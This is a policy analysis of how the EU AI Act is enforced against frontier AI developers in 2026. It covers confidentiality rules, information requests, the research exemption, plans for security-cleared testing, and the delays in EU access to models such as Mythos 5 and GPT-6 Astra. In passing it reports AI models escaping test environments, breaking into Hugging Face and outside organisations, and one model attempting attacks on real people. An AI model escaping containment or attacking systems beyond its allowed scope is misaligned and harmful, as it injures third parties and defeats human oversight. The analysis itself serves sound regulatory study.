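A company that hands over weights or attack records will want to know who else may see them. Article 78 obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect business secrets, source code, public and national security interests, and information classified under EU or national law. Officials may ask only for strictly necessary data, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

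The July regulation extends these duties to outside experts, and the Commission can end the appointment of an expert who fails to maintain adequate protection. Members of the Scientific Panel sign a confidentiality declaration before they begin, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

This partly answers the argument for a small circle of security partners, since the AI Office does not let just anyone read a company's list of flaws. However, a duty of confidentiality only governs conduct. It does not ensure that staff are vetted or that rooms are secure against eavesdropping by foreign intelligence services.

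Article 78 also governs what the AI Office may pass on. The Commission can exchange confidential information with the regulatory authorities of non-EU countries if an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. UK AISI and CAISI have no regulatory powers, so it is doubtful that either counts as a "regulatory authority". When the EU uses its most powerful means of obtaining information, it may therefore get material that it can't readily share with the two bodies best able to interpret it.

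### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within about three weeks of gaining them. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. This fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Virkkunen said on 26 August that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

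Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separate letters to more than 30 companies were about copyright.

The question about outside evaluators matters for relations with the UK and US because the AI Office could learn from a full answer what UK AISI and CAISI had been allowed to test. Neither institute has to report this to the AI Office. The AI Office can therefore use its legal powers to learn about voluntary testing, at least in outline.

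Virkkunen also said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. So in practice the regulator also relies on cooperation, and makes formal demands only where cooperation leaves gaps. Mätzler, who saw the supervision before August from the companies' side, likewise calls it "very cooperative".

The most serious gaps concerned two incidents disclosed in the summer. OpenAI said in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that a model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

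OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (Constantin, 2026). *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (The Next Web, 2026) dates these requests to October. The Euronews report, from 14 October, established only that the requests had been sent by then, and some of the questions may date from August.

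Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had gone on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their security and risk assessment. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the regulator apparently still lacked a reliable count of the incidents.

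On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Supporters of compulsion think this is how the system should work. The companies chose what to disclose, the disclosure fell short, and the AI Office could insist on more. Neither company is known to have refused. If UK AISI had found the documents inadequate, it could only have asked again.

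A sceptic would note that by early December the AI Office had publicly announced no evaluation, corrective measure or finding about the incidents. This pace is normal for the Commission, which opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, within months but imposed no fines in the first year. It may be too slow for models that developers replace every few months. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November wanted the Commission to use its full range of powers, escalating from evaluations to market removal and fines.

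It is unclear how soon a company risks a fine for ignoring a request. Stan writes that refusal is punishable on its own, which matches the wording of Article 101. Euractiv writes that the Commission must send a second request before it can impose a fine. Article 91 slightly supports Euractiv's reading, because the warning required in each request covers bad answers but not failure to answer.

It is also unclear which incidents companies must report. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a further security incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in by a model may not meet that definition if it causes little lasting damage.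 The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches more clearly, but it is voluntary.

### Does the Act cover a laboratory test?

The strongest objection to the case for compulsion is that the AI Office's powers may start too late. Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act largely does not regulate testing until a company places its model on the market. If the Office can use its powers only from that point, a pre-release tester's most valuable work will already be ending.

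The companies can rely on two provisions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, separately excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before that point. On this reading, if Heron escaped from a test in California six weeks before its planned release, it would not yet legally be a general-purpose model, so its developer would owe no risk assessment or incident report for it. The lawyers Euronews consulted said more broadly that the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach.

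The exemption is reasonable because researchers have to be able to build and break experimental models without documenting each one for a regulator. Developers who test for dangerous behaviour will sometimes find it, and a law that treated every alarming result as a possible breach would discourage them from testing.

Lawyers who read the Act more broadly begin with Article 55, which covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, adds that companies should take measures throughout a model's life and evaluate it before it first goes on the market. The duty to notify can also arise during training. These provisions would make little sense if the Act applied to a model only from its release.

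The companies can reply that Article 55 may only require a developer to have done the work by the time it sells the model, so that poor testing becomes a breach only on release. Under that interpretation, the AI Office could investigate Heron's escape once Heron went on sale, but it would have no breach to investigate if the company scrapped Heron after the escape.

A second argument for the Commission concerns models that a company uses itself. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer also places a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. So if the developer's engineers already rely on Heron for their daily programming, the company can't easily call it just a research prototype.

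This argument applies only in the EU, because the Act says a company puts a system into service when it uses or supplies the system there. Engineers working in San Francisco don't meet that definition. The company would meet it if its staff in Dublin or Munich used Heron for ordinary work. The rule about internal use also comes from a recital, and EU courts use recitals to interpret the binding articles, not to create duties.

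The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. One could argue that a test stops being a laboratory test when the model starts attacking real organisations. But an unintended escape fits the Act's definition badly, and a developer would say that its test environment was meant to keep the model away from the real world.

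*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act can reach many ordinary research practices despite its exemptions for scientific research, product-oriented research and open source. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch take a middle position on incident reports in Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, arguing that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents of the same kind may not be.

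OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in the EU, so both have current duties to manage risk and protect those models. How a company contained its last test is good evidence of how it meets these duties. The exemption most directly threatens the bolder theory described by Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents themselves count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission may not need that theory, because a request for information about models on sale has a much stronger legal basis.

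On balance, the text seems to let the AI Office examine the past development of any model that a company later sells in the EU. For a model that is never sold there, the companies have the better argument. No court has ruled on either point, and the first judgment would probably follow a fine, since the company would have a strong reason to appeal. The day after enforcement began, Stan reported that the Commission could now evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not expressly grant that power, and whether it covers unreleased models is disputed.

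### Models kept out of the EU

A company can also avoid the Act by not offering its model in Europe. This became a practical issue in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS had little doubt that the model was powerful enough to count as one with systemic risk, but was much less sure that the EU had any authority over it.

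CMS considered whether the Act might apply to a model that is blocked in the EU, since people could still use it to break into European computers. The Act covers some foreign companies when the output of their AI is used in the Union. But that provision concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and the duties in Articles 53 and 55 fall on developers that place models on the EU market. It would take an ambitious reading of the Act to say that a model is placed on the EU market when someone uses it to attack a computer there.

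CMS also thought Anthropic could fall back on the research exemption, because the restricted programme probably did not count as real-world testing. This is open to challenge because the Act treats a model as available on the market when a company supplies it for use in the course of commercial activity, even free of charge, and sets no minimum number of customers. If one of the selected organisations had used Mythos Preview in the EU, the Commission could have argued that Anthropic had already placed the model on the European market. The Commission would not have that argument if the programme were limited to organisations in the United States.

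The Commission could in principle have designated Mythos Preview as a model with systemic risk on its own initiative. CMS expected it to be cautious, since designation would probably have achieved little. The Commission had no enforcement powers over these models at the time, so the episode does not show what it could do today.

Supporters of compulsion reply that few developers can afford to stay out of the EU for long. They are probably right about ordinary commercial models, since a company that wants European customers must eventually meet the regulator's requirements. But the regulator's strongest sanction is exclusion from the market, and that threat is weakest for a model that its developer considers too dangerous for general sale. If Heron is going to a few dozen American organisations, its developer loses little by leaving Europe out, so the regulator has little leverage. Pressing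 hard might even lead the company to postpone the European release, which would give the AI Office less to examine than before.

ENISA's testing of Mythos 5 fits this pattern. It grew out of an offer that Anthropic made in June 2026, two months before the AI Office gained the power to demand access. That power was in force by the time the tests were under way in September, but the EU was still working by invitation.

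## The case for giving the EU a security-cleared testing capacity

The AI Office can demand a frontier model's weights, but holding a copy makes it a target for anyone who wants to steal the model. If Heron's developer handed over the weights, the Office would need computers powerful enough to run them, a building that foreign intelligence services could not easily enter or bug, and vetted testers. Without these, officials would be right to hesitate before using their strongest power on the most dangerous models.

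The best reason for giving the EU a security-cleared testing capacity is that it could then receive sensitive test material and judge it well. People who favour this can accept most of the argument for sharing such material only within a small circle of security partners, and still think Europe should qualify to join. A cleared European team could store attack records and model versions without safeguards under conditions acceptable to developers and allied governments. It would also have the skill to assess what it received. Someone who has never run a cyber test will struggle to tell whether Heron's six successes in ten attempts reflect real ability or a badly built test network.

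### Forty people

The Commission did not plan for a large AI Office. According to Euronews (2024), it expected to need about 100 staff, 80 recruited from elsewhere and 20 transferred from within the Commission. It did not expect any extra money for them in the EU's 2021–2027 budget.

The Office has since grown to more than 140 people, but few of them test models. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people on 28 July 2026, five days before enforcement began. In a parliamentary answer reported by Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen said the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The New York Times found about 40 in late September, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). The figures may count slightly different groups, but they show no sign that the unit grew much during the summer, when it gained its powers and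 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

An earlier article in European Business Review recommended more than 200 staff for the Office's safety and compliance units, the number Virkkunen had promised for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act.

Recruitment is part of the problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. At the time, the Office had no lead scientific adviser and its safety unit had no head. The Decoder adds that hiring takes months, and candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends that governments pay AI experts nearly what industry does, because its other proposals all depend on having such experts in-house.

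Security vetting would at first make hiring harder, since it adds another wait and rules out some candidates. EU citizens who have worked at UK AISI are one promising source of recruits. Friederike Grosse-Holz, one of the safety unit's first staff members, came from there.

The Decoder reports that UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public funding, but does not give the period the funding covers. By April 2026, UK AISI had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models that were not yet publicly available. The AI Office has about 40 people, who also have to read Model Reports, question companies and prepare enforcement, so the gap in testing capacity is larger than the difference in headcount.

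CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations on $10 million a year, probably in part because it borrows specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce. A small European team might do something similar if national agencies were willing to lend it specialists, but those agencies would insist on security clearances.

### What the Commission buys in

For now the AI Office makes up part of the shortfall with contracts. In May 2025 the Commission opened a tender for technical help with systemic risks, which MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) valued at €9 million. The post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists €2 million for cyberattacks, €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and another €1.8 million for loss of control. Harmful manipulation and broader social risks were allotted €1.2 million each, and software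 to test AI agents €1.08 million.

For each type of risk, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and at what point a model becomes too dangerous. They also build tests that the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes as "private to the Commission". Keeping the tests private makes them more useful because developers cannot train their models on the questions.

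The non-profit FAR.AI leads the group that won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI says in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) that the work will last three years and include attacking models to see how much they could help someone build a weapon. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the work on social risks. If all six contracts run for three years, the EU is spending about €3 million a year on them.

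UK AISI and CAISI also buy outside help. UK AISI ran a £2.3 million fund for outside evaluations from October 2024 to March 2025 (AISI, 2025). In October 2025, CAISI chose a Texas company to develop chemical and biological tests under an agreement capped at $3 million (Signature Science, 2025). CAISI and the AI Office also share a supplier. SecureBio, a member of the FAR.AI group, had already won a CAISI contract to develop biological tests when the AI Office selected it (SecureBio, 2026). It may not be free to reuse that work, but its staff know what both customers want to measure.

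Contractors are a poor substitute for cleared officials when the material is secret. Under the Commission's security rules, a company needs a facility clearance from its national government to handle classified information above the lowest level on its own premises. FAR.AI and SecureBio are American, and one of their subcontractors, GovAI, is British. The EU would therefore rely on the US and British governments to vet some of its main experts.

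The Scientific Panel does not fill the gap either. It is an advisory body, not a laboratory. Its members sign a confidentiality declaration, but no one has checked their backgrounds.

In July 2026 the European Commission promised a more permanent testing capacity. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that most leading pre-release evaluators are based outside the EU and calls it urgent to have some of that expertise within it. The Commission will invite bids to set up an "EU evaluation capacity" that must cover cybersecurity, and according to its press release, it expects this to be operating in 2027. The new body would test models and safeguards independently and give developers the option of a European outside evaluator, but it would not certify that a model complies with the AI Act.

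Political support for more capacity is broad. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that members of the European Parliament demanded urgent action from the Commission in a committee debate on Mythos on 6 May 2026. Axel Voss, a German member from the same party as the Commission's president, later complained that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. On 16 November the European Group on Ethics and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They want Europe to have more expertise and better testing infrastructure, so that it can evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it.

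Official support for clearances is much harder to find. The ethics group and the scientific advisers base their case on independence, and the Commission's plan mentions neither clearances nor classified information, although it proposes a working group on frontier models in defence. Clearances affect whom a testing body can hire and where it can put its computers. The Commission may regard them as a detail to settle later, but a body designed without them could be expensive to convert.

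### Where a cleared team could sit

The Commission already has rules for handling EU classified information, which has four levels, from Restricted to Top Secret. Staff may see Restricted material if they need it for their work and have had a security briefing. For anything higher, the employee's national security authority investigates them, and the Commission then decides whether to authorise access. The material must stay in secured areas, on computer systems that the Commission's security staff have approved.

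A secure laboratory for frontier models is harder to set up than a reading room for secret documents, because it needs a large number of specialised chips and the engineers who maintain them also need vetting. The Commission could avoid some of the cost by leaving the weights with the developer and storing only the results.

The simplest route would be to give security clearances to part of the AI Office's safety unit. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, calls for an AI Office that can evaluate offensive cyber skills in-house instead of relying on developers' own attestations. It complains that ENISA had to spend weeks petitioning a private American company for access to Mythos. The paper does not discuss clearances, but an in-house team that tests how well a model attacks real software would soon hold material worth stealing. Clearing part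 of the unit would put the testers next to the people with legal powers, but it would also take some of the Office's scarcest staff away from their present work while they waited for vetting.

ENISA could host the team instead. It already works with national cybersecurity agencies, and EU law requires it to adopt security rules based on the Commission's. Under the July plan, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are to open a secure testing platform by the end of 2026. But participants will use the platform to find out how useful AI is for defending networks, and they will bring their own access to models and pay their own costs. The Commission says the platform is not for judging whether a model complies with the AI Act. ENISA would need a new task and different specialists to find out whether Heron is too dangerous to sell.

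National bodies have the strongest security credentials, and neither Germany nor France would have to build a security culture from nothing. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) approves the products the German government uses to protect its secrets. France set up its AI evaluation institute, INESIA, in early 2025. INESIA brings together existing public laboratories and the national cybersecurity agency, and the prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps run it.

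In the spring of 2026, European cybersecurity agencies lacked access to Mythos Preview. Of the eight national agencies that Politico approached about the model, only BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party* quoted the Dutch agency's spokesman as saying that the real impact of the flaws was hard to verify "without technical details". BSI's secure buildings and vetted staff were evidently not enough to get it a copy of the model, which is evidence against expecting clearances alone to secure access.

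A network of national bodies would also need a way to test on the AI Office's behalf. The only hint of this in the July plan is a statement that the new capacity will build on expertise emerging in the member states. Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. One likely arrangement is for Germany and France to second cleared specialists to Brussels for a few years. The EU's intelligence analysis centre already relies partly on staff lent by national services.

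Hungary has made the most ambitious proposal. In October 2026 it circulated an informal paper that included a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of experts from the EU. Zoltán Tanács, the science and technology minister, said in Bede's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) that the experts would join developers during development and testing, assess the risks, and could slow or stop work on a model if necessary. Tanács compared this to recent proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but said companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

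The Hungarian design would let the EU do without much of the secure laboratory, because testers who work inside the company don't have to move the weights to Europe. They would also see a model early, when UK AISI has been most useful. Some companies may not resist the idea. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators embedded in the company.

The Commission can take a model off the European market, but nothing in the AI Act clearly lets it halt a training run in California. Giving FAST the power to stop development would require new EU legislation and, for American laboratories, the consent of the companies and probably of the US government. A version without that power would be much easier to agree on, but its work would resemble what UK AISI already does.

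Even a team inside the laboratory could end up checking the company's work by the company's own standards. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI scored the task as completed, on the assumption that the model could have done it. That was a cautious choice, but another developer could score the same refusals as failures, which would make the model look much safer. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that it can compare and challenge them. A European team would need enough experience to recognise these choices without being told, which again depends on hiring.

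### National security belongs to the member states

The main legal objection comes from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". On this view, a Brussels team that studies how AI could help attack power stations or build weapons is doing work that belongs to the member states, and giving its staff security clearances makes that clearer.

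Supporters can reply that a security clearance protects information without changing the purpose of the work. The AI Office would still be assessing whether a commercial product is safe enough to sell. EU bodies already handle classified information in civilian programmes. The Galileo satellite system, for example, has an encrypted service for governments, and an EU agency helps manage its security. Under a separate treaty, Commission inspectors have checked civil nuclear material for decades, but they do not inspect material for defence purposes. The Court of Justice has also held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

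This is probably enough to defend a cleared unit that tests models for compliance with the AI Act, but it would not be enough for one that collected intelligence on hostile states or advised on military operations. Much useful work falls between the two, such as designing a cyber test around the methods of a real group of attackers. The EU could do this only with information that national agencies chose to give it, because the treaties also let a member state withhold information whose disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Article 4(2) therefore restricts a cleared team's access to information more than it threatens the team's existence.

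### Twenty-seven governments

Another objection is that a secret shared with the EU reaches all 27 member governments. UK AISI answers to one government, and American officials can assess how well that government keeps secrets. With the EU, they would have to assess 27 governments that have different relations with Russia and China and different records on leaks.

The Commission does not send classified documents to every member state by default, and it needs the consent of whoever supplied the information before passing it on. So a British report on Heron could in principle stay with half a dozen named people.

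However, those people's clearances would rest on investigations by their own countries, so a foreign partner would have to trust several vetting systems. The AI Act also requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. If a secret British finding had prompted the evaluation, the Office would have to explain its plans to the 27 governments on the Board without revealing the reason for them. It could probably point to other evidence in most cases, since frontier models attract plenty of public testing. A small unit with a short list of readers would reduce the risk of leaks, but a partner who distrusted even one of the governments involved might still hold back its most sensitive results.

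### Secrets inside a regulator

The third objection is that a cleared unit might learn things it could not share with its enforcement colleagues. Suppose UK AISI gives the unit a classified record of Heron's attack on the simulated network. The enforcers want to demand stronger safeguards, but most of them have no clearance. Clearing them would only partly solve the problem, because the developer has a right to answer the case against it, and the regulator would find it hard to defend a fine in court if it could not show the developer its evidence.

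The unit could use the British record as a lead. It would tell the enforcers that Heron's cyber skills deserve a closer look, and the AI Office would then run its own test under Article 92 and use the results as evidence. The company could see and challenge all of that evidence, while the British record stayed secret. This takes time and requires a team good enough to reproduce the finding. The method would fail if even the subject of the British test were secret, and the unit would then know about a danger that its colleagues could not act on.

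Some supporters of a separate testing body also hope that developers would speak to it as freely as they do to UK AISI, because it would be separate from the enforcers. The evaluation capacity planned for 2027 would only partly provide that separation. The Commission intends it to support the AI Office's regulatory work, and Model Reports must include any available reports from outside evaluators. If the new body found a serious weakness in Heron before release, the developer would itself have to send the finding to the regulator.

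## Was it secrecy that delayed European access in 2026?

A security-cleared European team would bring more models to Europe only if secrecy had kept them away. Between April and September 2026, American developers offered, delayed or withheld five models with strong hacking skills. UK AISI, ENISA and the AI Office got very different access to these models, and the dates allow a rough test of why.

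### Four explanations

The models may have been too dangerous to show to anyone without a long record of keeping secrets. If so, models with similar hacking skills should have been treated similarly, whichever company built them. UK AISI should have received them early, and ordinary businesses should have waited longer than public agencies.

The developers may also have decided for themselves whether to give access. A company might withhold a model out of caution or to avoid the work of supporting another tester, or it might offer the model to win a regulator's goodwill. Access would then vary between companies without any government asking for it.

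If the US government caused the delays, they should start and end when the government makes relevant decisions. They should affect OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and British testers as well as European ones.

The EU may instead have lacked the agreed terms, protected computers and suitable staff needed to receive a model safely. If so, most of the delay would have come after a developer offered access. UK AISI, which has tested unreleased models since 2024, would not have faced this delay, and the EU should receive the next model faster once it had made arrangements for one.

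These causes can overlap. American officials might put pressure on a company precisely because they fear what its model can do.

### Mythos Preview and OpenAI's offer

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave access only to a small group that included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). The company reasoned that a public release would endanger critical infrastructure. UK AISI tested the model that month and published its results. The AI Office held talks with Anthropic but got no access, as its director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed to a European Parliament committee on 6 May. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Sioli nevertheless told the committee her office's own analysis had found "significant capabilities".

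Secrecy can partly explain the delay, since UK AISI works with the British security services and the AI Office has no such partners. But Anthropic had announced Mythos's hacking ability, and UK AISI had published a success rate. The sensitive information was the list of unrepaired flaws that Mythos had found. Testers don't need that list to measure the model's ability, although anyone with access to the model could start to rebuild the list.

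Anthropic soon wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which about 50 were already using, including the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. The White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* puts the planned total at roughly 120. Its account comes from Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed administration official. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* cites a Wall Street Journal report that adds a reason unrelated to secrecy. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

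Anthropic disputed the point about capacity. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was talking with the government about how to bring in more parties.

The reports describe the 70 newcomers as companies, and nobody has said publicly that an EU body was among them, so the White House may not have kept Mythos from Brussels in April. But the spokesperson did confirm that, by 1 May, Anthropic was discussing with the US government who else should get the model.

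OpenAI, by contrast, was offering the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, a new model that could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, Politico reported on 11 May. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, had written to the Commission and said that the company had also begun contacting member states and wanted to help them defend their institutions, utilities and other infrastructure. In the headline of LaCasse's article, OpenAI "grants" access, but the article itself describes an offer and continuing talks. The episode is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was willing to provide access, but not of how fast the Commission could receive a model.

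In the same weeks, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, citing short notice. Thirty members from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen asking that ENISA get access, according to The Next Web. LaCasse describes Anthropic's competitors as presenting themselves as alternatives. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to make Brussels an offer, because doing so required little of it while Anthropic was under criticism.

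### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. According to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (1 June 2026), Anthropic told the Commission over the following weekend that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations. The offer did not go to the AI Office.

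By 1 June, 55 days had passed since Anthropic unveiled Mythos. The EU's security arrangements are a poor explanation for that part of the delay, because the known talks about them came after the offer. Anthropic could have judged privately that ENISA was not ready, but it has not said so.

The EU's lack of preparation explains the delay after the offer much better than secrecy does. A source close to the talks told Agence Europe in June that the priority was to agree terms for future access and that "we" had to put a secure framework in place. The source is unnamed but apparently spoke for the European side, which had little reason to invent a weakness of its own.

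From 12 to 30 June, the American directive then barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and from Fable 5, a more restricted version of the same model. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide. Fable 5 became widely available again once the directive ended, but at first Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. The directive accounts for 18 days of ENISA's wait, and American restrictions of some kind probably account for more of it.

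However, UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes a security incident that month in which the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. UK AISI therefore had the model at least 41 days before the Commission confirmed that ENISA had it. The public record does not show whether this was because Washington approved Britain first or because UK AISI was ready and ENISA was not.

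Businesses also gained access before ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reported on 24 August that Anthropic was extending the model to companies' security teams, with safeguards and compulsory human review. By September, Project Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO, according to Techzine. It is hard to see how secrecy explains ENISA's delayed access when so many others could use the model.

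Secrecy might still explain the delay if ENISA needed more than a customer does, such as a version of Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. A company might check its own software with the filters on. But Techzine reports that ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defensive purposes, which sounds much closer to what a customer gets. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA received, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tests are comparable with UK AISI's.

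Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. His confirmation came 101 days after the 1 June report of the offer and 156 days after Anthropic unveiled the original Mythos. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counts three months from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners, which is the fairer measure for that model.

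The secure testing platform that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are building was not due until the end of 2026, so the EU evidently did not need it to receive Mythos 5. Whatever was missing in June must have been more modest, perhaps a contract, rules for handling results or a few secure computers. The two sides also had issues other than security to settle. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reports they argued for months over the nature and scope of ENISA's access, which could mean anything from the version of the model to what ENISA was allowed to tell the AI Office.

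The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, 39 days before Regnier's announcement. In May, Regnier had said that the Commission would use them to get access to Mythos if needed. The approaching date may have encouraged Anthropic to settle, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

ENISA got its access by agreement, though The Next Web calls its tests one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work. The AI Office has made compulsory requests about the summer's break-ins, but only for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes these requests as the rules' first test.

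### Two launches in September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. UK AISI tested Astra before its public release, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ENISA had Astra within about a week, but neither body received Mythos 5.1.

The Financial Times first reported that UK AISI had not received access, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged it, according to Stan. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had not received access either. The refusals are therefore well established, but the reason for them is unclear.

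| Model and developer | Body | Access | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic | UK AISI | Tested in April | Less than a month after unveiling | UK AISI's published results |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic | AI Office | None by 6 May | At least 29 days after unveiling | AI Office director |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI | Commission, including the AI Office | Offered by 11 May | Handover unconfirmed | Press report quoting Osborne |
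| Mythos 5, Anthropic | UK AISI | Testing in July | At least 41 days ahead of ENISA's confirmed access | UK AISI's incident report |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | ENISA | Confirmed 10 September | 101 days after the reported offer | Commission spokesman; unnamed sources for the offer |
| Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | UK AISI and ENISA | Withheld at launch on 1 September | No date given for access | UK AISI director; Commission spokesperson |
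| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | UK AISI | Before release on 3 September | None | Cabinet Office spokesperson |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | ENISA | By 10 September | About a week after release | Commission spokesperson |

All the access in the table was voluntary.

### Why did OpenAI's model arrive so much faster?

ENISA waited a week for access to GPT-6 Astra and 101 days for Mythos 5, which counts against secrecy as the main explanation. Both models were skilled at attacking computer systems. OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber capabilities at its launch and claimed that it had overtaken Anthropic's models. If the danger of these capabilities had determined the wait, ENISA should have waited at least as long for Astra.

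Two other differences between the cases could explain the contrast, even if OpenAI was no more cooperative than Anthropic. OpenAI released Astra to the public, so it would have gained little by refusing it to ENISA, whereas Anthropic has never made Mythos 5 generally available. ENISA had also spent the summer working out how to receive Mythos 5. If it could use the same staff, computers and rules for Astra, OpenAI benefited from months of preparation that Anthropic's offer had prompted. ENISA began testing the two models within days of each other, as one would expect if the EU became able to receive such models at about that time.

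The companies' conduct in May is a fairer comparison because neither model was then available to everyone. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, also ranked Mythos and GPT-5.5 together, above the less sophisticated tools companies were already using to repair their software. OpenAI wrote to the Commission while Anthropic was turning down a meeting with the Parliament. This difference is the best evidence that the developers' own choices mattered.

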